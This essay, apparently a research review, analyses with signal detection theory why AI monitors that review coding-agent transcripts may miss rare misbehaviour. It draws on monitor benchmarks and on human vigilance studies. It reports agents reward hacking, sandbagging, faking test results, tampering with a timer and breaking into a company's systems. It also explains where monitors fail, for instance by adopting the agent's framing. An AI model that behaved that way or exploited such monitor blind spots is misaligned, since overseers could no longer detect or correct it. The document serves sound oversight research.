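# Do AI monitors see what they expect and miss rare misbehaviour?

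## What AI monitors do and the ways they can miss something

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now also work as agents that write software, run commands and use websites, often for hours with nobody watching. Each session leaves a transcript, a record of the instructions the agent received and everything it wrote and did. Some transcripts contain misbehaviour, such as a faked test result or a step the user had forbidden. There are far too many transcripts for people to read, so developers use a second language model, called a monitor, to check them for misbehaviour.

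AI monitors usually have no misbehaviour to find. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) ran monitors over 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. The monitors marked severe cases of an agent weakening the checks on its own work in 1.9% of the sessions from a public dataset and in 0.0% of Transluce's own. People miss a larger share of the same targets when those targets become rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Whether language models do the same is an empirical question, and it is harder to pose properly than it looks.

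### From transcript to alert

A monitor receives a transcript, instructions on what to look for and, generally, the agent's original task. The instructions can be very broad or limited to a single rule. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tests 22 language models as monitors, gives them a request and a response and asks for a general audit of safety and integrity. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), the monitor follows an agent through a team chat and checks only whether it breaks a rule against sharing a certain value. Monitors sometimes receive long transcripts in pieces. For the *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, researchers split each transcript into chunks and repeated its first five messages in every chunk so that the monitor always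 saw the task.

A monitor gives either a verdict or a score. In the simplest format that Yang and colleagues use, the monitor outputs only "true" or "false". In a second format, it must also name the kind of misbehaviour, grade its severity and quote the evidence. Zhang's monitor outputs yes or no, with separate marks for tough calls and severe cases. Suspicion scores run from 0 to 10 in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* and in the MALT work, and from 0 to 1 in METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026).

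A transcript raises an alert when the monitor's score reaches a chosen threshold. METR ran each monitor on innocent transcripts and set the threshold at the score that flagged 5% of them. For one pairing of a GPT-5 monitor with an agent, the threshold was only 0.12, so a transcript that the monitor rated 88% likely to be innocent could still raise an alert.

The 5% figure is based on METR's estimate of roughly how high a false alarm rate its staff could handle during an evaluation. At that rate, its best monitors in October 2025 caught 87% of reward hacking (cheating to get a good score on a task) and 78% of sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false alarm rate, the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking but still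 only around 80% of the sandbagging.

Other monitors review actions before they run. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that OpenAI uses for its coding agent Codex. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area and needed no review. The monitor reviewed the other 720 and denied 7. In 4 of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in 3 it stopped and asked the user. People therefore had to consider only 3 actions. Any action the monitor wrongly approved would be among the 713 it let through, which no person had any reason to check. Nothing flags a miss when a monitor is in use, so to count misses, someone has to establish independently which cases were bad.

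### Counting the errors

Take an invented monitor that reads 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 really contain misbehaviour.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 80 hits | 20 misses | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 false alarms | 9,405 correct passes | 9,900 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all cases that contain the target, here 1%. The miss rate is the share of targets that the monitor fails to report, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The hit rate is the remaining 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alert, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%.

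The base rate affects the share of alerts that are genuine, but not the two error rates, because each of those is calculated from a single row of the table. Of the 575 alerts above, 80 are genuine, about 14%. If half of the 10,000 transcripts contained misbehaviour and the monitor worked exactly as before, 94% of its alerts would be genuine. A reviewer who moved from that set of transcripts to the original one would think the monitor had got much worse. The drop would come from misbehaviour being rarer, not from the monitor expecting less of it.

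Laboratory tests tend to contain a higher share of misbehaviour than real traffic. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, each of the 1,505 misbehaving responses is paired with a harmless one, so the base rate is exactly 50%. Real traffic looks more like Zhang's sessions, though the percentages for those sessions are based on what monitors flagged, so they leave out misbehaviour the monitors missed and include false alarms.

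### Sensitivity and criterion

A monitor may miss misbehaviour because it cannot tell good transcripts from bad ones, or because it needs a lot of evidence before it flags a transcript. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, measures each of these with a separate number.

Suppose that every transcript yields some amount of evidence of misbehaviour. Harmless transcripts mostly yield little and guilty ones mostly yield more, but the two bell curves overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the peaks; a higher c means fewer reports. With H for the hit rate and FA for the false alarm rate:

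d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For the invented monitor, z(0.80) = 0.842 and z(0.05) = −1.645. Its sensitivity is therefore 0.842 + 1.645 = 2.49, and its criterion is −(0.842 − 1.645) / 2 = 0.40.

If misses rise from 20 to 33 in 100 and false alarms fall from 5% to 2%, d′ stays at 2.49 while c doubles to 0.81. The monitor still separates the two kinds of transcript equally well, but its threshold is stricter, and lowering it would undo the change. If misses rise by the same amount but false alarms stay at 5%, d′ falls to 2.08. The monitor now separates the transcripts less well, and changing the threshold can't fix that. c also rises, to 0.60, although the threshold has not moved relative to the harmless transcripts. This happens because the two peaks are closer together,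 which shifts the midpoint from which c is measured. A higher c is therefore weak evidence of a stricter threshold unless d′ has stayed the same.

When Yang and colleagues required monitors to quote evidence instead of giving only a verdict, Gemini 2.5 Flash's miss rate fell from 15% to 7%, but its false alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%. By the same formulas, its d′ fell from 1.39 to 1.27 and its c fell from −0.34 to −0.84. The extra hits came mostly from flagging more readily, even though the new prompt told the monitor to be conservative. Qwen3-14B was an exception, as both of its error rates fell and its d′ rose from 0.80 to 1.20.

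The simple formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which may well be false for language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small models (two versions of Llama 3 and one Mistral) on factual questions over 168,000 trials, using the probability that a model assigned to its own answer as the evidence. In every condition, the evidence was more spread out for correct answers than for wrong ones. The estimated ratio of the narrower spread to the wider was often below 0.65, whereas equal curves would give 1. Unequal curves can make a change of threshold look like a change of sensitivity. For example, if the ratio is 0.6 and a hypothetical monitor starts from the same 80% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate, changing only its threshold to reach 2% false alarms would raise the calculated d′ from 2.49 to 2.65.

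One safeguard is to plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The best monitors that METR tested reached 0.96 on reward hacking and 0.91 on sandbagging. Cacioli found that instructions to answer boldly or cautiously did not shift the models' criterion in an orderly way. The cautious instruction produced some refusals and lowered sensitivity, so telling a language model to be more careful may change its sensitivity as well as its criterion.

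### Five causes of a miss

The easiest cause of a missed detection to fix is a threshold set too high. In these cases, which METR found relatively common, the monitor describes the relevant behaviour in its written review but scores it below the threshold. Staff can lower the threshold if the monitor gives a score, but if it gives only a verdict, they can adjust only the prompt. Lowering the threshold also helps only if the monitor uses intermediate scores. METR reports that most of the monitors in the MALT work rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, so moving the threshold within that range would change little.

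A monitor could also misread evidence as something familiar before any threshold applies. It might take an odd command for the ordinary one it resembles, much as proofreaders sometimes read the word that ought to be on the page. In a case reported by METR, OpenAI's o4-mini gave a score of 0 to a run in which the agent had tampered with the clock that timed its own program. The monitor explained that the agent had made valid optimisations and left the timers alone. That explanation is consistent with a misreading, but equally consistent with the model never having properly processed the decisive line. A related bias is to favour the agent's own account of events. Hall and Thompson relay a warning from METR researchers who used AI agents to read some 1,300 transcripts after OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers found that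 GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent under review.

People are known to stop searching too early, as when they look at an image for a while, find nothing and move on. Language models are only loosely comparable, because when a transcript fits into the prompt, all of it enters the computation. But the model's written reasoning may stop after a few checks out of many, and a monitor that opens files for itself in a large archive has to decide when it has opened enough.

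Sometimes a monitor misses misbehaviour because it falls outside the assigned task. A monitor given the prompt from *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* estimates how likely it is that the agent is breaking one rule about one value. If the agent kept that value secret but deleted a database, the correct score would be 0. This resembles inattentional blindness, in which people busy with one task fail to report something unexpected but plainly visible. In a monitor, the cause may simply be the wording of the instructions.

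Finally, a monitor can miss a signal in a long input. The middling monitors that METR tested, such as GPT-4o, more often failed to notice anything at all on longer tasks, where transcripts tend to be longer. Splitting transcripts into chunks shortens the input but makes misbehaviour rarer among the inputs the monitor checks. If 1% of transcripts contain misbehaviour, and in each of those it occupies one chunk out of twenty, only one chunk in 2,000 contains it.

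### Isolating the effect of expectation

Expectation could act through the first three causes: a monitor that expects no misbehaviour might require stronger evidence before reporting it, read the evidence as innocent, or stop searching too soon. Narrow instructions, long inputs and the difficulty of the task cause misses however common misbehaviour is. The gap between 87% and 78% in the MALT results arose at the same false alarm rate, and METR suspects that much sandbagging leaves no trace in an agent's output. Misbehaviour in real use may be both rarer and subtler than staged misbehaviour, in which case monitors would miss more of it even if rarity had no effect on them. A high miss rate alone could result from any of these causes.

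To isolate the effect of expectation, an experimenter has to keep the items the same, change only how common misbehaviour is, and see whether the miss rate changes. For example, the experimenter could mix 100 transcripts containing misbehaviour with 100 harmless ones, then mix the same 100 with 9,900 harmless ones, including the original hundred. The model, instructions and threshold stay fixed. If the monitor misses 20 of the transcripts containing misbehaviour in the first mixture and 33 in the second, their difficulty cannot explain the increase. The harmless transcripts common to both mixtures help to show what changed. Fewer false alarms on them would suggest a stricter criterion, while an unchanged number would suggest weaker sensitivity. The design needs many transcripts, since a base rate of 1% requires 99 harmless ones for each one containing misbehaviour.

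Unlike a person at a screening desk, who remembers the last hundred empty bags, a language model monitor that starts a fresh session for each transcript remembers nothing of the earlier ones. The mixture of test items therefore cannot affect it, and it will miss the same items in both runs, apart from random variation in its output. Rarity can affect a monitor only if the model has some information about it. The prompt may include earlier cases or a batch of transcripts to judge together, or the instructions may say that misbehaviour is rare. The model may also have learned from training data in which misbehaviour was rare. Changing the mixture of test items will not reveal that effect, so the experimenter has to train otherwise identical models on different mixtures and give them the same test.

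## What theory predicts when misbehaviour is rare

An observer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should report fewer targets when targets become rare, and will then miss a larger share of them. This follows from arithmetic, even if the observer's attention never lapses. Whether the extra misses count as a fault depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm.

### The best threshold

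Suppose a monitor reads a transcript and estimates the probability of misbehaviour from the base rate and the strength of the evidence. If it raises an alert, the expected loss is the probability that the transcript is harmless times the loss from a false alarm. If it raises no alert, the expected loss is the probability of misbehaviour times the loss from a miss. It should raise an alert when the second expected loss is larger than the first.

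Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining a base rate with new evidence, splits the odds of misbehaviour into two factors:

odds of misbehaviour given x = p/(1 − p) × L(x)

L(x) is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often evidence of exactly this strength comes from guilty transcripts than from harmless ones. Putting the costs in and rearranging gives the rule for reporting:

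L(x) > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and the base rate is 50%, the right-hand side is 1, so the monitor should report whenever the evidence favours guilt at all. At a base rate of 1%, the right-hand side is 99, so the monitor should report only when the evidence favours guilt by more than 99 to 1.

If the two bell curves are equally wide, L(x) equals e raised to the power d′x, with x measured from the midpoint between the peaks. Taking logarithms gives the best criterion:

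c = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the same result in terms of rewards. The loss from a miss is the reward for a hit minus the reward for a miss, and the loss from a false alarm is the reward for a correct pass minus the reward for a false alarm. They also warn against calling any threshold optimal without naming the goal, because the threshold that maximises accuracy usually differs from the one that maximises reward.

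Take a monitor with a sensitivity of 3, somewhat better than the invented monitor with a d′ of 2.49.

| Base rate | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 7% | 7% | 93% |
| 1% | 1 | 1.53 | 51% | 0.1% | 80% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.76 | 23% | 1.2% | 40% |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 7% | 7% | 12% |

If misses and false alarms count as equally bad, the miss rate rises from 7% to 51% when the base rate of misbehaviour falls from 50% to 1%, even though the monitor separates good transcripts from bad just as well. Among 10,000 transcripts with 100 bad ones, the threshold set for the 50% base rate would produce about 7 misses and 661 false alarms, while the stricter threshold set for 1% produces 51 misses and 12 false alarms. Total errors drop from 668 to 63, which raises accuracy from 93.3% to 99.4%.

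In the last row of the table, a miss counts as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. This weighting cancels the effect of the base rate, so the best threshold returns to its original value. A monitor that misses half of all sabotage may therefore be using the best threshold for a weighting that nobody would have chosen. Grading by plain accuracy weights the two errors equally, even if the grader hasn't considered how to weight them.

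Rarity also raises the miss rate far more for a weak monitor than for a strong one. With d′ at 1.5, and misses and false alarms treated as equally bad, the ideal miss rate rises from 23% at a base rate of 50% to 99% at a base rate of 1%, so the monitor hardly ever reports anything. With d′ at 5, the ideal miss rate rises from 0.6% to 6%.

The formula can also show how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm for a given threshold to be the best choice. For the invented monitor, with 20% misses and 5% false alarms at a base rate of 1%, a miss must be about 36 times as bad. An operator who thinks a miss is closer to 500 times as bad should lower the threshold.

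People fall short of this ideal observer, which knows the base rate, the payoffs and its own sensitivity. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) note in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that people don't easily adapt their criterion to payoffs and tend to overestimate how often rare events happen. Overestimating the base rate would by itself make them miss fewer rare targets than the formula implies. The likelihood-ratio rule holds for curves of any shape, but the formula for c requires equal widths, which Cacioli found in none of the three language models he tested. The percentages above illustrate the mechanism but would be poor forecasts for any particular monitor.

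### Alerts that nobody believes

Holding the threshold steady as targets become rare keeps the misses down, but then most alerts are false. With H for the hit rate and FA for the false alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives:

share of alerts that are real = pH / (pH + (1 − p)FA)

With 93% hits, 7% false alarms and a base rate of 1%, the share is 0.0093 / (0.0093 + 0.0693), or about 12%.

Axelsson (1999) applied this to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small site with a few dozen users and one security officer, who also has other duties. The site's computers log a million records a day. Two intrusions occur each day and each affects about ten records, so about 1 record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion.

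Suppose intrusions are rare, and a detector catches all of them while raising a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless events. A third of its alarms are still false. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the share of alarms that are real falls from 66% to 58%. If the false alarm rate instead rises to 1 in 1,000, that share falls to about 2%, with about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness much more than its ability to spot intrusions does.

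A longer version published in 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, compared this requirement with published test results. A few detectors came close to meeting it. Several others had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. At the assumed base rate, roughly 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would be real. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, judged that the warning still applied.

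Axelsson thought that if only a small share of alarms were real, the officer would soon learn to ignore them all. He relied on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most people have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. He had no experiments on security staff, so he was extrapolating. His prediction fits the findings in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of a monitor for its coding agent. It reports that users who had to approve the agent's actions one by one approved 93% of them, and that over time people stopped paying close attention to what they were approving.

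The same arithmetic applies to language-model monitors. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that go wrong partway through a task, tested a monitor built on GPT-4.1-mini. It caught 95.4% of the bad runs and flagged 5.6% of the clean ones. At the benchmark's base rate of 8.1%, about 60% of its alerts would be correct. At 1.9%, the share of public coding sessions in which Zhang's monitors marked severe cases, 25% would be correct, and at 0.1%, under 2% would be.

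Some monitors miss more misbehaviour, while others raise more false alarms. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) showed models only the opening steps of a task, before any overt misbehaviour, and asked them to predict whether misbehaviour would follow. The paper then recalculated the results for a base rate of 8%. That figure is the share of user requests that are malicious, used because the paper had no figure for misbehaving agents. Every flag that GPT-5.4 raised was correct, but it missed 31% of the bad cases. Gemma 3 27B missed only 14%, but about two thirds of its flags would have been false. None of the seven model versions compared kept its miss rate to 25% or less while getting at least 70% of its flags right. The recalculation changed only the arithmetic, not what the models read, so it cannot show whether rarity affected their judgement.

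An operator with too many false alarms can pay for more reviewers, let the alerts pile up or raise the threshold. Raising the threshold costs little, but it lowers the detection rate along with the false alarm rate. Anthropic made a related trade-off with its monitor, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A fast first pass, with instructions to "err on the side of blocking", stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second pass, with written reasoning, re-examined the flagged actions, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

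Sensitivity rose from about 2.9 to 3.6 and the criterion from −0.07 to 0.85, by the formulas for d′ and c. The reasoning helped the monitor tell good actions from bad, and it also made the threshold much stricter. Whether the stricter threshold was an improvement overall depends on the base rate and on how harmful each kind of error is. Assuming that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, this threshold would be the best one if a miss were about 47 times as bad as a false alarm. According to Anthropic, a false alarm usually means the agent has to retry once. A damaged production database would be far worse than 47 retries, though a deleted branch might not be. The calculation is rough because the miss rates are based on only 52 real cases.

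Operators see false alarms every day but not misses, so most of the pressure on them is to flag fewer transcripts. In the worked example with d′ at 3 and a base rate of 1%, misbehaviour makes up 0.07% of the transcripts that the monitor passes at the lenient threshold and 0.5% at the strict one. Both sets would look clean at a glance. Even at the strict threshold, where the monitor misses half of all misbehaviour, an auditor would have to read about 200 passed transcripts to find one miss.

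### Where an expectation can enter

A monitor that starts afresh with each transcript cannot learn from earlier ones that misbehaviour is rare. Any expectation that affects its verdicts must therefore come from its training data, its prompt, the other items in the same context or the threshold that its operator sets.

Training can build a base rate into the monitor's scores. In logarithms, Bayes' rule becomes a sum:

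log-odds of misbehaviour = ln L(x) + ln(p/(1 − p))

A classifier trained for accuracy learns the whole sum, and the share of bad examples in its training data sets the second term. If 1% were bad, that term is −4.6, and an operator who flags everything scored above 50% is applying the strict threshold from the table without having chosen it. The training set of *StepShield* contains 639 bad runs and 639 clean ones, so a classifier trained on it would learn a second term of zero. Where misbehaviour is rare, its false alarms would far outnumber the real alerts. An operator who knows the base rates in both training and deployment can correct for the difference by adding a constant to the log-odds.

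Most language-model monitors are general-purpose models that haven't been trained on such a set, but they can still lean heavily towards one answer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes pilot work in which four commercial models judged whether a person or an AI had written short German chat messages. No model labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI with any of five prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 had written some of the messages and recognised at most 14% of its own. Its confidence ratings ranked AI messages above human ones more often than not (areas under the curve of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt), so it could partly tell the texts apart even though it hardly ever reported an AI author. This may be because human text dominated its training, but the pilot didn't test that.

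An operator can tell the monitor in its prompt that misbehaviour is rare. If the stated base rate drops from 50% to 1%, an ideal observer lowers its log-odds of misbehaviour by 4.6. Laubrock compared models from six open-weight families with this standard, again on judgements of authorship. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, shifted less than the ideal observer would, while most of the versions further trained as assistants shifted more. If d′ is 3 and misses and false alarms count equally, an ideal observer would miss 51% of targets at the 1% base rate. A monitor that shifted half as much again would miss 79%, and one that shifted only half as much would miss 23%.

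A prompt can also indicate how bad each kind of error is, as Anthropic's instruction to lean towards blocking implicitly does. Base rates and the harm from errors enter the rule only as a product, so "misbehaviour is rare" and "false alarms are very harmful" should push the threshold the same way. An experimenter cannot tell from the threshold's position alone which of the two a monitor is responding to, but can check whether a prompt has moved the threshold without changing sensitivity. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which examines when language models decide to act, makes this check by plotting how often the model answers yes against the strength of the evidence in each question. The steepness of the curve corresponds to sensitivity, and the point where the answers switch from mostly no to mostly yes corresponds to the threshold, or criterion.

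Other items in the same context can create an expectation without anyone stating it. An ideal observer that starts by treating every base rate as equally likely, then sees n harmless cases in a row, estimates the chance that the next one is bad as 1/(n + 2). After 18 harmless transcripts, that estimate is 5%. If d′ is 3 and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best threshold would then miss 30% of bad transcripts, compared with 7% at a base rate of 50%. The order of transcripts in a batch could therefore affect detection even if they are unrelated to each other.

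A long transcript can have a similar effect because its early steps are also a run of harmless cases. Anthropic found that in most of its monitor's misses, the monitor correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as having the user's consent, sometimes because the user had approved something similar earlier in the session. The monitor also did worse on dangerous actions when it could read the agent's messages and tool outputs. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the verdict.

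The operator's threshold is different because it depends on a person's expectations. When an operator raises the threshold after months of false alarms, the real base rate affects the monitoring system, which then misses more misbehaviour even though the model hasn't changed. An experiment on the model alone would find no effect of rarity.

### Whether the unusual hides or stands out

Expectation might change the evidence itself as well as the threshold, and psychologists have two opposed theories of how it does so in people. In Bayesian accounts, the brain combines what it senses with what it expects, so people tend to perceive what they expect. For example, someone who enters a dark kitchen sees the kettle in its usual place and is usually right. In cancellation accounts, the brain suppresses what it predicted, which leaves the surprising part more vivid.

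Experiments conflict on whether people perceive expected or unexpected events more readily. In *Action Biases Perceptual Decisions Toward Expected Outcomes*, people were more likely to perceive the outcomes they expected their own movements to have. The researchers attribute this to a bias in how people accumulate evidence, which raises both hits and false alarms, rather than to better sensitivity. *Perceptual suppression of predicted natural images* found the reverse after showing people streams of pictures in a predictable order. When pictures later competed for perception, those that had broken the order had the advantage. The more recent *Violating statistical structure impairs detection of deviant and incidental events* counts against cancellation, the idea that perception suppresses expected input, because breaking a learned pattern made people worse at detecting the events that broke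 it.

The same disagreement applies to language models, which learn in their main phase of training to estimate how probable each next piece of text is. This training might bias a monitor towards the usual reading, so that it mistakes a line that switches off a safety check for the routine setting that normally appears there in logs.

The reasoning that models wrote in *PreAct-Bench* fits this explanation better than it fits an overly strict threshold. GPT-5-mini sorted the cases that several Qwen3 models missed by the type of error in their reasoning. Few errors came from refusing to suspect harm without more proof. Far more came from trusting a procedure because it looked formal and official, or from judging each step separately without considering the steps together. The largest of these models, Qwen3-30B, had a miss rate of 27% without written reasoning and 52% with it. But the tasks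 were designed so that every step looked acceptable on its own, and another model's sorting of written reasoning is indirect evidence of what caused a verdict.

The same training also supports the opposite prediction, that rarity makes misbehaviour easier to detect. A model that estimates the probability of text can also measure how surprising the text is, because surprise is calculated from probability. A command with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise, and a command with a probability of 1 in 1,000 carries about 10 bits. A strange command should therefore stand out after hundreds of routine ones, especially if the routine commands are very similar to each other.

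Security engineers have long used this principle in anomaly detection, which treats anything unusual as suspect. But most unusual behaviour is innocent, and the anomaly detectors that Axelsson reviewed had false alarm rates far above what he thought tolerable. Anomaly detection can also miss misbehaviour that looks ordinary as text, such as an agent's report that all tests passed when it never ran them.

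Surprise might also register inside a model without affecting its answer. Laubrock trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of the open-weight models as they read texts by people and by AI. The probes separated the two kinds well, while the models' own answers separated them poorly and often ranked them the wrong way round. Similarly, an odd command could leave a clear trace in a monitor's internal activity, and the monitor could still pass the transcript.

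Both predictions could be true of the same monitor, because one is about rarity in training and the other is about rarity in the batch being checked. The monitor may struggle to recognise a kind of misbehaviour that hardly appeared in training, but a familiar kind may stand out more when it is the only case in a batch of twenty.

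## Laboratory experiments on people searching for rare targets

Some experiments show people something that contradicts a lifetime of experience, while others ask them to find a familiar target that appears in only one display in fifty or a hundred. People do worse with both kinds of rarity, though probably for different reasons, and under some conditions rarity makes them report too many targets.

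### Playing cards in the wrong colours

Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed 28 students five playing cards each through a tachistoscope, a device that displays pictures very briefly. Between one and four of the five were trick cards, printed in the wrong colour for their suit, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to one second. After every showing the students described what they had seen, and two correct answers in a row counted as recognition. On average, they needed 28 milliseconds to recognise a normal card and 114 to recognise a trick card. They recognised every normal card when it was shown for 350 milliseconds, but failed to recognise a tenth of the trick cards even when these were shown for one second.

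All but one of the students at some point reported a trick card as an ordinary one, changing either the colour or the suit to fit. Some reported a red six of spades as a normal six of spades, and others as a six of hearts. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times. Half of the students reported a compromise when they saw red spades or clubs, such as a purple six of spades or a six of clubs in red light. Sixteen were confused at times about what they were looking at, including one who said "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like!" after seeing a red spade for 300 milliseconds.

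Students recognised trick cards much faster once they had seen one. They took 360 milliseconds to recognise the first trick card if it was the first card they saw, and 420 if they had already seen normal ones. They took 230 for the second trick card and 84 for later ones. (These figures are inconsistent with the overall average of 114 milliseconds, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.) Practice with the device doesn't explain the improvement, because practice on normal cards alone produced none. Trick cards were common within the session, so the expectation that slowed the students down must have come from years of seeing ordinary cards.

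Bruner and Postman concluded that people resist perceiving what they do not expect. Horner and Tung re-examined the experiment in 2011. FORRT's entry for *On the Perception of Incongruity* in a database of replications lists their outcome as mixed and quotes them as calling their findings "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities". Sensible guessing could produce many of the same answers without any resistance. A student who has caught only a black colour and three symbols does well to guess spades or clubs, because every black card in a normal pack is one or the other. The experiment did not measure sensitivity and criterion separately, so it cannot show whether the students saw a black spade or inferred one.

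### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching for German submarines missed more of them the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test Mackworth built. People watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white surface in equal steps, one every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred steps, the pointer skipped a step, and the watcher had to report it. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

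*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the National Academies, reports that detection fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. A half-hour break restored performance completely. In another version, people who were also waiting for a telephone message did worse overall, but they improved sharply when it came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Mackworth told a further group to expect more skips at a certain point in the watch. An ideal observer would lower the criterion for reporting a skip at that point, but the information made no difference to the group's performance.

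The skips were as rare at the start of a watch as at the end, so rarity alone cannot explain the decline.

### Missing more when targets are rare

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested whether people miss more targets when targets are rare. Volunteers searched arrays of objects that looked somewhat like X-ray images of baggage, said whether a target was present, and received feedback on their answers. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the arrays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the arrays did. The researchers suggested that after many correct "absent" answers in a row, people ended each search sooner, until they were stopping in less time than it takes on average to find a target.

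Fleck and Mitroff (2007) asked in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* whether people really failed to see these targets. Their 20 volunteers looked for a tool among up to 18 grey photographs of toys, birds, clothes and food. They searched 200 displays at a base rate of 50%, 200 at 10% and 1,000 at 2%. The table shows the results for the ten volunteers who could not change their answers. The values in the last three columns come from applying the formulas for d′ and c to the group's average error rates.

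| Base rate | Miss rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Best c if both errors are equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.74 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.73 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.73 | 1.37 | 1.04 |

The miss rate tripled while sensitivity stayed the same. The sensitivity estimates match so closely partly by luck, since the false alarm rates come from only about seven, four and six false alarms. From the highest base rate to the lowest, the criterion rose about three quarters as much as an ideal observer's would. But at every base rate, people needed more evidence than that observer to report a target. At the 2% base rate, they answered as though a false alarm were more than three times as bad as a miss, even though they had been told to treat the task like airport security, where no dangerous item must get through, which implies that a miss is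 worse.

Habit could also explain these numbers, without a stricter threshold. Someone who has pressed "absent" forty times in a row might press it again and notice the target a moment too late, which would also raise misses and lower false alarms. To test for this, Fleck and Mitroff gave their other ten volunteers a key that reversed their previous answer. As the base rate fell, these volunteers missed 8%, 19% and 27% of targets on their first answers, but 4%, 10% and 10% after corrections. Of the corrections, 94% were of misses. Even the people without the key slowed down by 161 milliseconds after missing a rare target, although nobody had told them about the error. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that the extra misses were mostly errors of action, in which people saw the target but answered too fast.

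The conclusion is too broad for the evidence. Ten people are too few to show that the remaining rise, from 4% to 10%, was due to chance. The volunteers also averaged under three seconds per display, while a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and so has more time to catch a slip. Fleck and Mitroff themselves thought hasty answers were unlikely to explain radiologists' misses.

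In *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) let people correct their answers while searching realistic images of luggage. People still missed targets more often when they were rare. A hammer among a few separate photographs is obvious once someone looks at it, but people may look at a weapon under a tangle of other objects without noticing it, and then being able to correct their answer doesn't help.

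Slowing people down has not prevented these misses either. Wolfe and colleagues penalised volunteers for answering too quickly, but miss rates stayed high. Fleck and Mitroff objected that people might have waited before starting to search, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists forcing people to respond more slowly among several changes that failed to raise detection. Hasty key presses probably cause many misses in fast, simple searches, but the low-prevalence effect also occurs in searches where haste is an unlikely cause.

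### A stricter threshold and a shorter search

Wolfe and Van Wert proposed a fuller explanation in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (2010). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a leading account. In this account, a searcher decides both whether the item under inspection provides enough evidence to count as the target and whether the search has gone on long enough to answer "absent". When targets become rare, people demand more evidence, so they reject targets that they have inspected. They also give up sooner, which leaves some targets uninspected.

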